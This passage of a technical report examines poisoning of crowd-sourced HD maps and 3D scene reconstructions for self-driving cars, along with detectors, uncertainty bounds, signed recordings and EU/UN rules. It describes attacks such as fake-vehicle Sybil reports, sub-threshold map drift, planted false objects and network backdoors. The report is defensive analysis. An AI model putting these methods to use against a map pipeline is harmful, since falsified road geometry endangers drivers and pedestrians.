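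### False traffic and false geometry

A well-known real case of falsified crowd data involved traffic, not the shape of a road. In February 2020, Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin in a handcart. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Google Maps changed the street from green to red, although there were no cars around. The app treated each phone as evidence of a slow vehicle.

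A false traffic jam can change a car's route, as can devices that report normal speeds on a congested road. Vandalism of a street map, such as a false road closure or a deleted connection, can also change routes. These attacks can send a car down the wrong street, but the mapped lanes and kerbs there are still correct. Poisoned 3D geometry changes the mapped road edge itself and can affect localisation and planning even when the route is right. None of the studies discussed here documents an attacker changing the geometry of a commercial HD map.

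Traffic data is also easier to fake than a lane edge. Raponi and colleagues describe how one computer could run many emulated phones with false satellite positions, without any device near the street. A false lane edge needs images or LiDAR points that show the edge, or at least a detected line in the right format. If a provider accepts only detected lines and keeps no images, the difference in effort largely disappears.

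### From uploads to a released map

A provider that builds its map from data collected by ordinary cars typically works in five steps. The cars upload either raw data or the lines and signs they have detected. The provider aligns the uploads, because each car's position may be wrong by metres. It then merges them into one estimate for each map entry, compares this estimate with the stored map to detect changes, and releases the accepted changes to the fleet.

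Alignment removes the effect of some false reports. The software usually shifts each upload until shared landmarks, such as poles, line up, so if an attacker moves an entire upload by 1.5 metres, this step moves it back. To survive alignment, the false report has to move the lane edge relative to the poles, as with the displaced lane above.

Change detection needs a threshold, or small measurement errors would cause constant updates. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep each shift below it. If each release becomes the reference for the next one, ten shifts of 15 centimetres add up to 1.5 metres. A provider can detect this by also comparing each new map with an older map it trusts, such as the last professional survey.

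### Merging honest and false reports

The rule for merging reports determines how much a minority of false ones affects the map. Suppose honest cars report a lane edge at its true position, 0 metres, and false reports place it at 1.5 metres.

| Reports | Mean (m) | Median (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 honest, 5 false | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20 honest, 21 false | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 1 honest, 2 false | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With 20 honest reports and 5 false ones, the mean moves by 5 × 1.5/25 = 0.3 metres. This exceeds the usual 10 to 20 centimetre target for HD maps, but is just within the 32 centimetre limit that Wijaya and colleagues cite for one simple vehicle model. The median stays at 0 because most reports are honest. On a quiet road with one honest report and two false ones, the median moves the full 1.5 metres, while the mean moves 1 metre. A provider should treat a median of three reports as weak evidence, even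 if two of them agree closely.

Honest reports also contain errors, which give the attacker some influence over the median. If the errors of the 20 honest cars have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the 5 false reports typically move the median by about 10 centimetres. The attacker can increase this shift by sending more false reports, but not by placing the false edge farther away.

Providers may also select the best uploads before merging them. *CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to score how clearly lane lines appear in each image, then merged the three highest-scoring local maps. This reduced the average error from 0.37 to 0.28 metres in tests with road images from a car in Beijing. The tests included ordinary problems such as blur and bad weather, but no attacks.

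A clear image can still give a false lane position. If 5 of 25 images came from an attacker and had the sharpest lane lines, selecting the top three could leave only the attacker's reports to merge, and both the mean and the median would be 1.5 metres. For barely visible lanes, the published scoring formula can also give a higher result when rain or blur is heavier, because it takes the absolute value of the visibility score minus a penalty for bad conditions. A provider could use such scores to discard unusable images, but it would need another check on whether the remaining reports are honest.

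### Fake vehicles and shared mistakes

A median works only if the provider counts real, separate contributors. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many contributors. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe such an attack on HD map updates, in which the attacker creates "fake drivers" with false satellite positions. They also describe message falsification, in which the attacker intercepts a real vehicle's report and changes it before it reaches the server. Digital signatures from a key stored in the car can expose altered messages, but they don't help if the car's owner is the attacker.

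Countermeasures have drawbacks. Raponi and colleagues point out that checks on the phone fail when its owner takes part in the attack. A server can look for groups of devices that suddenly jump to a new place, but this takes a lot of computing and threatens users' privacy. Excluding emulated devices limits which devices honest users can choose. These proposals concern navigation apps. A provider that accepts data only from known car models could exclude many fake devices more easily, but it would receive fewer reports.

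Wijaya and colleagues describe research on choosing contributors by trust and paying them according to the trips they make. Payment gives people a reason to invent trips even if they don't care about the map, and an attacker can build trust with months of honest reports. Limiting how much any one vehicle can influence a map entry would reduce the damage from both.

Honest cars can also make the same mistake. If a patch or a bright light beside the road misleads one car's network, it may mislead every car that uses the same network. The reports then agree, and neither the mean nor the median can correct them. If each report has a standard deviation σ and any two reports have a correlation ρ, the mean of *n* reports has a standard deviation of

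σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If individual reports have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, the average of 25 independent reports has a standard error of 6 centimetres. If the reports' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error is almost 22 centimetres, and even a million reports would only lower it to about 21, so collecting more reports from similar cars barely reduces the error.

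Agreement among different kinds of report gives a provider stronger evidence than agreement among many reports from one car model travelling in one direction within one hour. Cars driving the other way see the roadside from a different angle, and a LiDAR survey doesn't depend on the appearance of a patch. Reports from several days could also help, because the attacker would have to leave the equipment in place for that long.

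### Waiting for more reports

A provider can protect quiet roads by requiring more reports before it changes the map, but this also delays updates when the road really changes. If it requires reports from 20 separate vehicles, collecting them takes about 15 minutes on a road with 2,000 suitable cars a day and nearly a week on a road with three.

The median has the same drawback. Suppose roadworks really move a lane edge by 1.5 metres, and the provider still has 20 reports of the old position. The median won't reach the new edge until 21 cars have reported it. On the quiet road, cars would receive the old edge for a week, which could be as dangerous as a false one. Discarding old reports sooner updates the map faster, but it also leaves fewer honest reports for an attacker to outnumber.

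One compromise is to immediately mark a disputed map entry as uncertain, so that cars slow down there, and change it only later. Another is to accept some changes faster than others. A report that adds an obstacle could take effect quickly, because a needless stop is usually less dangerous than a collision. Removing a road edge could require a survey or a human check.

### Withdrawing a false entry

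Shaw and colleagues describe human validation as the standard way to check data quality, but too slow and costly for large maps. If a provider receives 1,000 suspected changes a day and each takes five minutes to check, it needs 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time people. An attacker who can't get a false edge accepted may still drive up this cost by submitting many plausible ones.

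When a false entry gets into the map, the provider can remove it most quickly by restoring an earlier version, but this also discards every genuine change made since then. A provider that records which uploads supported each entry can instead delete the attacker's uploads and recalculate only the entries they affected. It has to keep those records, and possibly the original images, for as long as an attack might remain undiscovered.

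Later uploads may also need correction, because cars that used the false edge to find their own position may have reported other features in slightly wrong places. If the edge was off by 1.5 metres and had a tenth of the weight in the position estimate, those reports would be off by about 15 centimetres. Developers would also have to replace any simulator scenes built from the affected data, since errors in those scenes can make test results wrong.

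The Phoenix recall shows how long a correction can take. Waymo began updating its maps on the day of the collision and finished two weeks later. All 672 vehicles were using the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the collision, and the regulator, NHTSA (2024), lists them as repaired by that date. Waymo owned every vehicle and could update them itself. A provider that supplies maps to several manufacturers would probably need longer, because some cars may be offline or awaiting the manufacturer's approval. It would also have to discover the error first, which Waymo did in Phoenix through a collision.

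## Detecting poisoned reconstructions and bounding their errors

A false edge, sign or obstacle in a map could cause a collision. Before releasing the map, its provider can look for traces of an attack in the data, compare the scene with independent evidence, or calculate how wrong the scene could be. The published tests of these methods are digital and mostly use rooms, single objects and general outdoor scenes rather than recorded drives.

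### Traces at four stages

A defender of a 3DGS scene starts with only the photographs, and can run image-forensics networks on them to look for signs of editing, such as unnatural noise around a pasted object. Structure-from-motion adds camera poses and sparse points, so the defender can check whether the photographs agree and whether any points lie in odd places, like the seed points in *StealthAttack*. During fitting, the software can log the loss, the gradients and the number of Gaussians. After fitting, the defender can examine the Gaussians.

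The clearest trace of an attack may appear at a later stage than the attack itself. For example, the faint texture that Poison-splat adds to photographs shows up mainly as extra Gaussians. An edit to a finished scene leaves no trace at the first three stages.

Bui-Huynh and colleagues measured these differences with a benchmark, Poison-3DGS, which contains 37 clean scenes and 414 poisoned variants from four families of attack. *StealthAttack* accounts for 120 variants, with 30 false objects in various sizes and at easier and harder viewpoints. The Poison-splat variants differ in how much pixels may change and what share of the photographs is altered. The other two families, 3D-GSW and GuardSplat, are watermarking methods, which hide a message in a finished scene so its owner can later prove ownership. The benchmark defines poisoning broadly enough to include them, although they don't plant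 false objects.

The researchers ran 15 detectors, none of them trained on the poisoned scenes. Each detector gives a scene a suspicion score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also lowered each detector's threshold until it caught 95 per cent of the poisoned scenes, then measured the fraction of clean scenes it flagged (the false-alarm rate). The table gives the AUROC and false-alarm rate of the detector with the highest AUROC for each stage and attack.

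| Stage | *StealthAttack* | Poison-splat | 3D-GSW | GuardSplat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.77, 62% | 0.50, 89% | – | – |
| Agreement between views | 0.58, 81% | 0.59, 89% | – | – |
| Sparse points | 0.77, 89% | – | – | – |
| Training behaviour | 0.78, 78% | 0.60, 92% | – | – |
| Finished scene | 0.68, 95% | 0.81, 49% | 0.69, 92% | 0.49, 97% |

The best result came from Gaussian-MAE, a network trained to fill in missing Gaussians. It flagged 18 of the 37 clean scenes when set to catch 95 per cent of the Poison-splat ones. No detector did better than guessing on GuardSplat, which alters only the values for view-dependent colour. DAGGER also made small changes to colour, so it might be equally hard to detect, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

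The table overstates how well the detectors would work in practice, because a defender doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. With the attacks pooled, the best detector at each stage had an AUROC of 0.62 for photographs, 0.59 for agreement between views, 0.69 for training behaviour and 0.62 for finished scenes. These detectors had false-alarm rates between 84 and 97 per cent.

Bui-Huynh and colleagues conclude that *StealthAttack* is easiest to detect from training behaviour, but their evidence is thin. The AUROC was 0.780 for training behaviour and 0.768 for photographs, and with 37 clean scenes this gap could easily arise by chance. They attribute the training signal to the noise that the attack adds during fitting. An attacker could probably remove much of this signal by leaving out the noise, and in tests by Ke and colleagues the attack still succeeded in six of seven scenes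 without the noise.

Poison-splat may also be easier to detect from the photographs than the table suggests. MVSS-Net, one of the image-forensics networks, had an AUROC of 0.29, so it usually rated poisoned scenes as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its score would give 0.71, but a defender would need to know in advance to do so. The detector in RemedyGS, which was trained on examples of this attack, classified nearly all images correctly. Training on a known attack evidently helps a great deal, but it may not help against a new one.

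Most image detectors in the benchmark are also more likely to wrongly flag a clean drive the longer it is, because they give a scene the score of its most suspicious photograph. If a detector wrongly flags one clean photograph in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 59 per cent of clean drives with 900 images.

### One poisoned tile in ten thousand

Even a much better detector would be hard to use on a large map, because poisoned tiles are presumably rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 tiles are poisoned, and a detector finds 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. It flags 95 poisoned tiles and 99,990 clean ones, so only about one flagged tile in 1,050 is poisoned. At five minutes per tile, checking every flagged tile by hand would take more than 8,300 hours.

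The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 before half of the flagged tiles were poisoned. Poison-3DGS has only 37 clean scenes, too few to show whether a detector meets that rate. A detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence). Testers would need roughly 30,000 clean scenes without a false alarm to establish the required rate.

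A provider could instead apply several checks and investigate only the tiles that fail all of them. With four checks that have the same error rates as the one above, about 81 poisoned tiles and 100 clean ones would remain. This assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Two detectors that examine the same photographs may both make errors on a glass façade, so the provider gains more from checks that use different evidence.

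### Searching a finished file for edits

A user who downloads a scene may have only its list of Gaussians. *GS-Checker* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries to find the edited parts of such a file. The program renders the scene from many viewpoints and runs an image-forensics network on each rendering. It then decides whether each Gaussian lies in an edited region by a vote across viewpoints. Voting removes some errors because a mistake by the network may not recur from other angles.

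The program next compares the Gaussians with uncertain scores to those scored as clearly edited or clearly authentic. It uses their position, size, rotation, opacity and colour, and moves each uncertain score towards the group that the Gaussian resembles more. The researchers tested the method on scenes they had altered with the editing tools GaussianEditor and Gaussian Grouping.

This approach detects added or repainted objects better than deleted ones. If someone removes a road sign, none of its Gaussians remain for the program to label, although the filled-in background may look unusual. A sign copied from elsewhere in the same scene might also go undetected, because its Gaussians would have ordinary sizes and colours.

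*GaussTrace* (Han, Luo and Wan, 2026) presents a method for estimating which versions of a file were made from which others. It compares the statistics of the Gaussians in each pair of files and simulates common edits, such as deleting the faintest 20 per cent of Gaussians. A language model then uses this evidence to propose a family tree and explain each link. The method needs no record of past edits, but its output is an inference. It also can't show that the oldest version matches the street.

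### Evidence from outside the fit

Checking whether the views of a scene agree won't expose a false object that appears consistently across them. Gao and colleagues proved this for defences that restore consistency. A provider therefore needs evidence that the attacker didn't control. The strengths and weaknesses of the five checks below are inferences from how the attacks work, because none of the studies of planted objects tested these checks on a road.

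**Held-out views.** The tester leaves some photographs out of the fit and compares them with renderings from the same positions. This can expose ruined scenes and objects that appear only from certain angles, but it can miss such objects if the held-out images are too far apart. The illusion planted by Ke and colleagues has a five-degree range, which covers about 1.7 metres of the car's path for a wall 10 metres to the side. If the car takes an image every 1.4 metres and the tester holds out every eighth one, the held-out images are 11 metres apart, and there is about a one in six chance that one falls within that range.

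Fitting the reconstruction eight times, with a different eighth of the photographs held out each time, would test every camera position but take eight times the computation. This check still fails if the attacker painted the same 3D object into every photograph, including the held-out ones. If the photographs come from different days, a real change to the road can look like an attack.

LiDAR can be used to check a reconstruction made from camera images. A laser pulse that returns from a wall 40 metres away normally shows that nothing solid stood in its path. If the reconstruction contains a car 15 metres away on the same line, either the LiDAR reading or the reconstruction is wrong. This check could expose false objects planted through photographs, objects added by a backdoor, and scenes with the wrong scale. It wouldn't expose a stop sign that looks like a clock, because the shape is correct.

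Small objects may get few lidar pulses. Beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 1 degree apart vertically are about 10 and 52 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A sign 75 centimetres square would get roughly ten pulses, while a kerb 12 centimetres high might fall between two rows until the car came closer.

The check fails if one contributor edits both the camera and LiDAR recordings. It also misses a displaced street if the software used the same false vehicle path to place the camera images and the LiDAR points. Road changes can cause false alarms when new photographs are compared with an old LiDAR survey, but not when both sensors record at the same moment.

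A second drive by another vehicle on another day can expose a poisoned upload, a scratched lens or a temporary attack on the LiDAR. It could also expose a backdoor like GhostSplat, even if the provider uses the same poisoned network for both drives, because the second contributor's images wouldn't contain the trigger. A printed patch that stays beside the road can mislead both vehicles, and so can a mistake that their networks share. Two drives may also disagree because the road changed between them. A third drive can help if the provider combines the reports in a way that a few false ones can't dominate.

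**Surveyed control points.** Surveyors can precisely measure the positions of a few fixed features, such as the corners of buildings. If two points 200 metres apart are only 180 metres apart in the reconstruction, the scene is 10 per cent too small. This check is good at detecting false LiDAR paths, false loop closures and attacks that shrink or move an entire scene, but it reveals little about a false sign or a missing kerb between the points. The provider must keep some points out of the alignment and use them only for testing, because software tends to reproduce the points it used to align the scene. A correct reconstruction will fail the test if a control point has moved since the survey, for example because someone replaced a pole.

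Comparing a new map with a trusted older survey can reveal missing edges, new obstacles and, over several releases, gradual shifts. It can also narrow the search for poisoned tiles. Suppose that 10,000 of the million tiles have really changed since the survey, and that all 100 poisoned tiles also differ from it. If the provider runs the earlier detector on only these 10,100 tiles, it flags 95 poisoned ones and 1,000 clean ones, so about one in 12 flagged tiles is poisoned. But the comparison alone isn't enough to distinguish an attack from roadworks, and it will miss a false entry that the old survey already contains.

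### Uncertainty about shape

A reconstruction can also come with an estimate of its uncertainty. *GO-PRE* (2026) points out that standard NeRFs and 3DGS scenes have no built-in measure of confidence, so researchers have to add one. The simplest approach is to fit the scene several times from different random starting values and see where the results differ. This takes a lot of computation, and it can miss poisoning because every fit to the same poisoned photographs may contain the same false car.

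Goli, Reading and colleagues (2023), in *Bayes' Rays*, estimate uncertainty from a single finished NeRF. They ask how far each part of the scene could move without changing the pictures. Their program places a grid over the scene and calculates how much a small shift at each grid point would change the colours of the rendered pixels. For one direction at one grid point, the uncertainty is

σ = 1/√(2m + 2λ),

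where m is the average squared change in colour per unit of shift, and λ is a small constant that keeps the result finite. If shifting a plain kerb changes the pixels by a tenth as much as shifting the edge of a sign, the kerb's uncertainty is about ten times as large.

The calculation takes about 90 seconds. In eight small scenes, half of them indoor scans, the estimates predicted depth errors nearly as well as ten separately fitted NeRFs did. The researchers also used the estimates to delete floaters.

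The program uses the finished NeRF and the camera poses, but not the photographs. It therefore measures how tightly the camera positions constrain the shape, not whether the photographs are accurate. Goli and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't capture inconsistencies between views. If an attacker paints a false car into photographs from many angles, those views will constrain the car's edges well, so the program will report low uncertainty.

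A similar method for 3DGS might do better against *StealthAttack*, which hides Gaussians where few cameras can see them. A Gaussian seen by only one camera can move far along that camera's line of sight with little effect on the image, so its uncertainty should be high. However, uncertainty should also be high for real surfaces that parked cars hide from most cameras, so a provider could treat it as a reason to collect more images, but not as evidence of an attack.

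*Bayes' Rays* measures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or conflict in the data, for example when a pedestrian appears in one photograph and not in the next. *Evidential Neural Radiance Fields* (Duan and Wong, 2026) estimates both in a single pass through the network. A painted object that conflicts with other photographs could increase aleatoric uncertainty, but so could reflections and passing traffic. An object that agrees with all the photographs would probably increase neither type of uncertainty.

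### Bounds on colour errors

An uncertainty estimate is more useful if we know how often the true error will exceed it. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the colour error at each pixel of a 3DGS rendering. It gives each Gaussian two extra numbers and combines them along each ray with the same weights as the colours. The results are predictions of the pixel's median error and its 90th-percentile error, which the true error should exceed only 10 per cent of the time.

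These predictions can be too optimistic, so the researchers check them against photographs that they didn't use for fitting. For each pixel of these photographs, they calculate

s = (e − q)/D,

where e is the real error, q is the predicted high error and D is the gap between the two predictions, or a small minimum value if the gap is smaller. They then sort the scores. With 999 pixels and a target of 90 per cent, they take the 900th smallest score, c, and use

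u = q + cD

as the bound for new pixels. If the predicted median error at a pixel is 0.02 and the high one is 0.06, the gap is 0.04. A correction of c = 0.5 then raises the bound from 0.06 to 0.08.

The correction brought the bounds close to their target on two of the three datasets. The share of pixels within the bound rose from 69.6 to 89.6 per cent on LLFF and from 80.1 to 92.1 per cent on Mip-NeRF 360. On the third dataset, LF, it was already 96.3 per cent before the correction.

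The guarantee holds on average over all pixels, not for every object or view. In a 1920 × 1080 image, a 90 per cent bound can fail at about 207,000 pixels. A sign measuring 40 × 40 pixels covers only 1,600, so the bound could fail at every pixel of the sign and still hold for 90 per cent of pixels overall.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning the scores of the new pixels and the checking pixels behave like random draws from the same collection. Xu and colleagues note that keeping the photographs separate doesn't by itself ensure this. An illusion at one chosen viewpoint violates the assumption, because the other viewpoints show nothing unusual. If the attacker has altered the checking photographs too, the bound describes how well the scene matches those photographs, not the street.

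### Proofs about a range of views

Some guarantees cover every image in a range. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the first of two papers with that short title, computes the darkest and brightest colour that each pixel of a 3DGS rendering could take as the camera moves through a given region. In one example, the camera moves 10 centimetres past a toy bulldozer, and every image it could record on the way lies between two computed images, one with the lower limits and one with the upper limits. An engineer might use such limits to prove that no object becomes visible while a camera turns through a certain angle.

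The difficulty is to keep the limits narrow. Suppose a Gaussian with a red value of 0.4 covers a sign with a red value of 0.9, and the Gaussian's opacity a is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 as the camera moves. The pixel's red value is

0.4a + 0.9(1 − a).

Bounding the two terms separately gives 0.28 to 0.36 for the first and 0.09 to 0.27 for the second, for a total of 0.37 to 0.63. This range is too wide because a has the same value in both terms. Simplifying the formula to 0.9 − 0.5a gives the true range, 0.45 to 0.55. With thousands of overlapping Gaussians, bounding terms separately soon allows almost any colour, so much of the method consists of rewriting the rendering steps to avoid this.

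The second paper, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to NeRFs and passed the limits on to networks that classify or detect objects. The researchers moved a camera in a full circle around several vehicles and divided the circle into tiny intervals. For a 3DGS scene of a car, sampled images showed the classifier to be correct in 96 per cent of the intervals, and the program could prove this for 77 per cent. For a truck, the figures were 72 and 32 per cent. The classifier doesn't necessarily fail in an interval without a proof, since the limits may just be too wide.

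These computations are slow. The proof for the car took almost 15 hours. Computing limits without a classifier took 4 to 43 minutes per test, for images from 50 × 50 to 160 × 160 pixels. At the 72-pixel image width the researchers used for a tree-lined street, the 40-pixel sign from the earlier example would be 1.5 pixels wide.

The abstract reports that the upper and lower limits are up to 3 per cent further apart than sampled images, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. For 3DGS scenes, the gap between the limits averaged 1.2 to 4.5 times the gap between sampled images. Sampling misses some possible images, so the true excess is somewhat smaller. For some pixels, the limits covered the full range of colours and so ruled nothing out.

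In principle, such proofs could help against an illusion that appears from only one position, because they cover the positions between test images. But the 3DGS version gives each Gaussian a fixed colour for simplicity, so it doesn't cover attacks that rely on view-dependent colour, such as CLOAK. The NeRF version lets colour depend on viewing direction.

A more basic limitation of both versions is that the analysis assumes the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality, as Ji and colleagues state. The limits allow for uncertainty in the camera's position and for specified changes to the scene, such as moving a Gaussian by up to a given distance, but they don't show that the original scene was right. If an attacker has deleted a parked car, the program could correctly prove that a detector never reports a car there, but the proof would be useless on the real street, where the car is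 still present.

### Signed recordings and file hashes

A provider can also record where its data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. With a common 256-bit hash, the hashes of a million map tiles need only 32 megabytes.

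A hash alone doesn't help if the attacker can replace both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature prevents this. A chip in the camera signs the hash of each image, together with the time and position, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the secret key.

The provider can continue the chain by signing a record of each processing step, with hashes of the input images, the software, the network weights and the finished scene. Map makers often make legitimate changes to images, such as blurring faces and number plates. The blurred image no longer matches the camera's signature, so the provider needs a signed record that links it to the original.

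Signatures of this kind would expose many of the digital attacks. The provider could reject photographs that someone altered after recording, and a user could detect edits to a finished scene. Signed weights would reveal a replaced network, but not a backdoor that the developer planted.

Refitting a scene from its signed photographs is a less exact test. Fitting usually involves random choices, so even without tampering, a second fit produces a slightly different file with a different hash. The provider has to compare the shapes and renderings of the two scenes and decide how large a difference to accept.

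A valid signature shows that a particular camera produced a file, but not that the file shows the street accurately. A camera will sign an image of a misleading poster or a projected pattern, or an image streaked by a scratched lens. A LiDAR will sign false points caused by a mirror or a spoofing laser, and a signed position can come from a falsified satellite signal. The vehicle's owner might also feed false images to the signing chip or point the camera at a screen.

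## Standards, rules and safety arguments for sensor-derived models

Before cars use a reconstructed map, someone has to decide which checks it must pass and how much evidence is enough. Engineering standards offer methods for deciding this, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Vehicle regulations are binding, but they mostly place duties on the vehicle manufacturer rather than the map supplier.

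### The same error under two standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise from an incomplete specification or poor system performance, even when no component has failed. For example, a live-map network might draw a straight road because a passing lorry hides the turn. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the standard's scope, so the standard doesn't cover the same mistake when someone causes it by hiding the turn with a roadside light. The 2022 text is the first edition, and in July 2026 ISO had a working draft of the next one.

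ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. A company that follows it lists what an attacker might target, works out possible attacks, rates their risks and decides how to treat them. The standard doesn't prescribe particular defences, so developers can use the analysis to protect a lane edge only if they recognise that it is worth attacking.

Two other documents are more relevant to learned models. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers training data as well as the finished model. It also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect its safety, which could include a network that builds maps in a data centre. UL 4600 describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous product, with explicit claims and the evidence for each. Both leave the developer to decide how large an error is acceptable.

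These standards can influence approval without being legal requirements. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 (hazards from component faults) and the forerunner of ISO 21448, and be able to relate them to ISO/SAE 21434. The manufacturer must ensure that its safety and cybersecurity departments communicate effectively, which could help when a map error might be either an accident or an attack.

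### What EU approval requires of a map

The EU regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, along a set route or in a car park. The EU has amended it since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, but the details below are from the original text.

A manufacturer must list "maps and positioning" among the main components of its driving system and describe every input, its working range and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover tampering, cyberattacks and problems with supporting systems outside the vehicle. The regulation doesn't specify where map data may come from or how accurate lane edges must be. Map makers usually aim for 10 to 20 centimetres, which is an industry target.

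The EU regulation makes compliance with two UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates a condition of approval. UN Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to protect the vehicle type. UN Regulation 156 has similar requirements for software updates. The EU regulation doesn't specify whether a new map tile counts as a software update. If a manufacturer treats tiles as ordinary data, it may leave them out of the controls it applies to software.

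After a collision, the vehicle's event records must show the time, the position and the software version, but the regulation doesn't require the map version. An investigator might then know where the car was but not which lane edges it was using.

The overall safety target is also hard to turn into a limit for a map. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets this limit. The 672 Waymo vehicles in the Phoenix recall would need about five years of driving day and night to reach that total. A manufacturer therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence and decide separately how much error to allow in a single tile.

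### The UN rules and their legal force

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the same rules for automated driving under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules have different legal force under each agreement, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, a UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that each country must separately decide whether to adopt.

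The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, giving them six months to object. It will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object.

| Rule | Legal force as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with later amendments |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force, with objections open until the end of January 2027 |
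| GTR 26 | No direct force on manufacturers without national rules |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, and mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 |

The dates for China come from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, sought comments on the draft GTR in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It explained that a country must start a process to adopt some or all of a GTR, but can give written notice that it is unable to. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance.

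The UN rules require a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after vehicles enter service. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. A proposed clarification of the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make clear that its examples aren't compulsory and that assessors must judge each case on its own merits. A manufacturer could choose how to argue that its map is safe, but the guidance wouldn't provide a standard argument.

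### When a reconstructed street is part of the test

The EU regulation has much more detailed requirements for simulators than for maps. A manufacturer must compare its simulator with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary. It must keep every simulator version that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. Simulation can't be the only basis for approval.

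The manufacturer chooses the allowed difference between simulated and real results, then justifies it to the authority. The results compared can be positions, braking times or detection rates. A detection rate is more useful than an average image error, because a rendering can have a low average error, and therefore a high PSNR, even if a sign is wrong.

The original text defines calibration as adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with a reference. Fitting a scene to photographs is close to this, though the text doesn't mention NeRFs or Gaussians. If fitting counts as calibration, the manufacturer would have to document how it fitted each street and which recordings it used. If the simulator relies on inputs from outside the manufacturer's team, the manufacturer must also explain why it trusts their quality and integrity. This should cover a downloaded scene, a car from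 a shared library or someone else's one-pass network.

The usual comparison with real tests is less informative for a neural simulator than for a game engine. A game engine uses the same rendering program for every street, so an accurate result on one street provides some evidence about the next. In a neural simulator, each reconstructed street has its own fitted parameters, and an attacker may have altered only a few streets. If five of 1,000 streets contain altered signs and the manufacturer compares 50 randomly chosen streets with their original recordings, it will miss all five about 77 per cent of the time.

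The manufacturer can check every street automatically by running the same detector on the original photographs and on renderings from the same positions. This would probably expose a stop sign that looks like a clock, if the photographs are genuine and include the affected viewpoint. Replaying the human driver's path, as Ghosh and colleagues do, could add evidence about the street's geometry along that path. The manufacturer could also extend Theocharous and colleagues' detector check from inserted cars to signs. The EU regulation requires none of these specific tests.

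GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on assessing such tools. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed a separate discussion of end-to-end driving systems. It notes that they depend less on HD maps but make it harder to find the cause of an accident. For these systems, a false scene in the training or test data may matter more than a false edge in a stored map.

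### Who is responsible for the map

The EU regulation makes the manufacturer that applies for approval responsible for the driving system's safety throughout its lifetime, but places no direct duty on map providers. The manufacturer must make suitable arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts, to ensure that they have documented safety processes, communicate across departments and undergo regular independent audits. A map provider that counts as a supplier takes on these duties through that arrangement. The regulation doesn't define "supplier", so the contract should state whether a company that only sends map data is one.

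The list of duties to pass on to a map provider is incomplete. It includes tracking and correcting failures during development, but not the separate duties to collect incident data and update vehicles already on the road. A contract would need to state how quickly the provider must report a suspect tile, who can withdraw it and how long the provider must keep the original recordings. It should also let the manufacturer check those recordings, because the provider could otherwise treat them as a trade secret.

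In an October 2026 paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency consider dividing responsibility differently by approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then undergo one assessment for use in several vehicle types. They warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. The paper covers complete driving systems rather than maps, but a separate approval for maps would probably face the same problems.

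### A safety argument for one map tile

The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a provider could argue that one tile is safe to use. The tile covers 200 metres of road and contains two lane edges, so it has 400 metres of edge. The provider claims that every part of both edges is within 20 centimetres of its real position.

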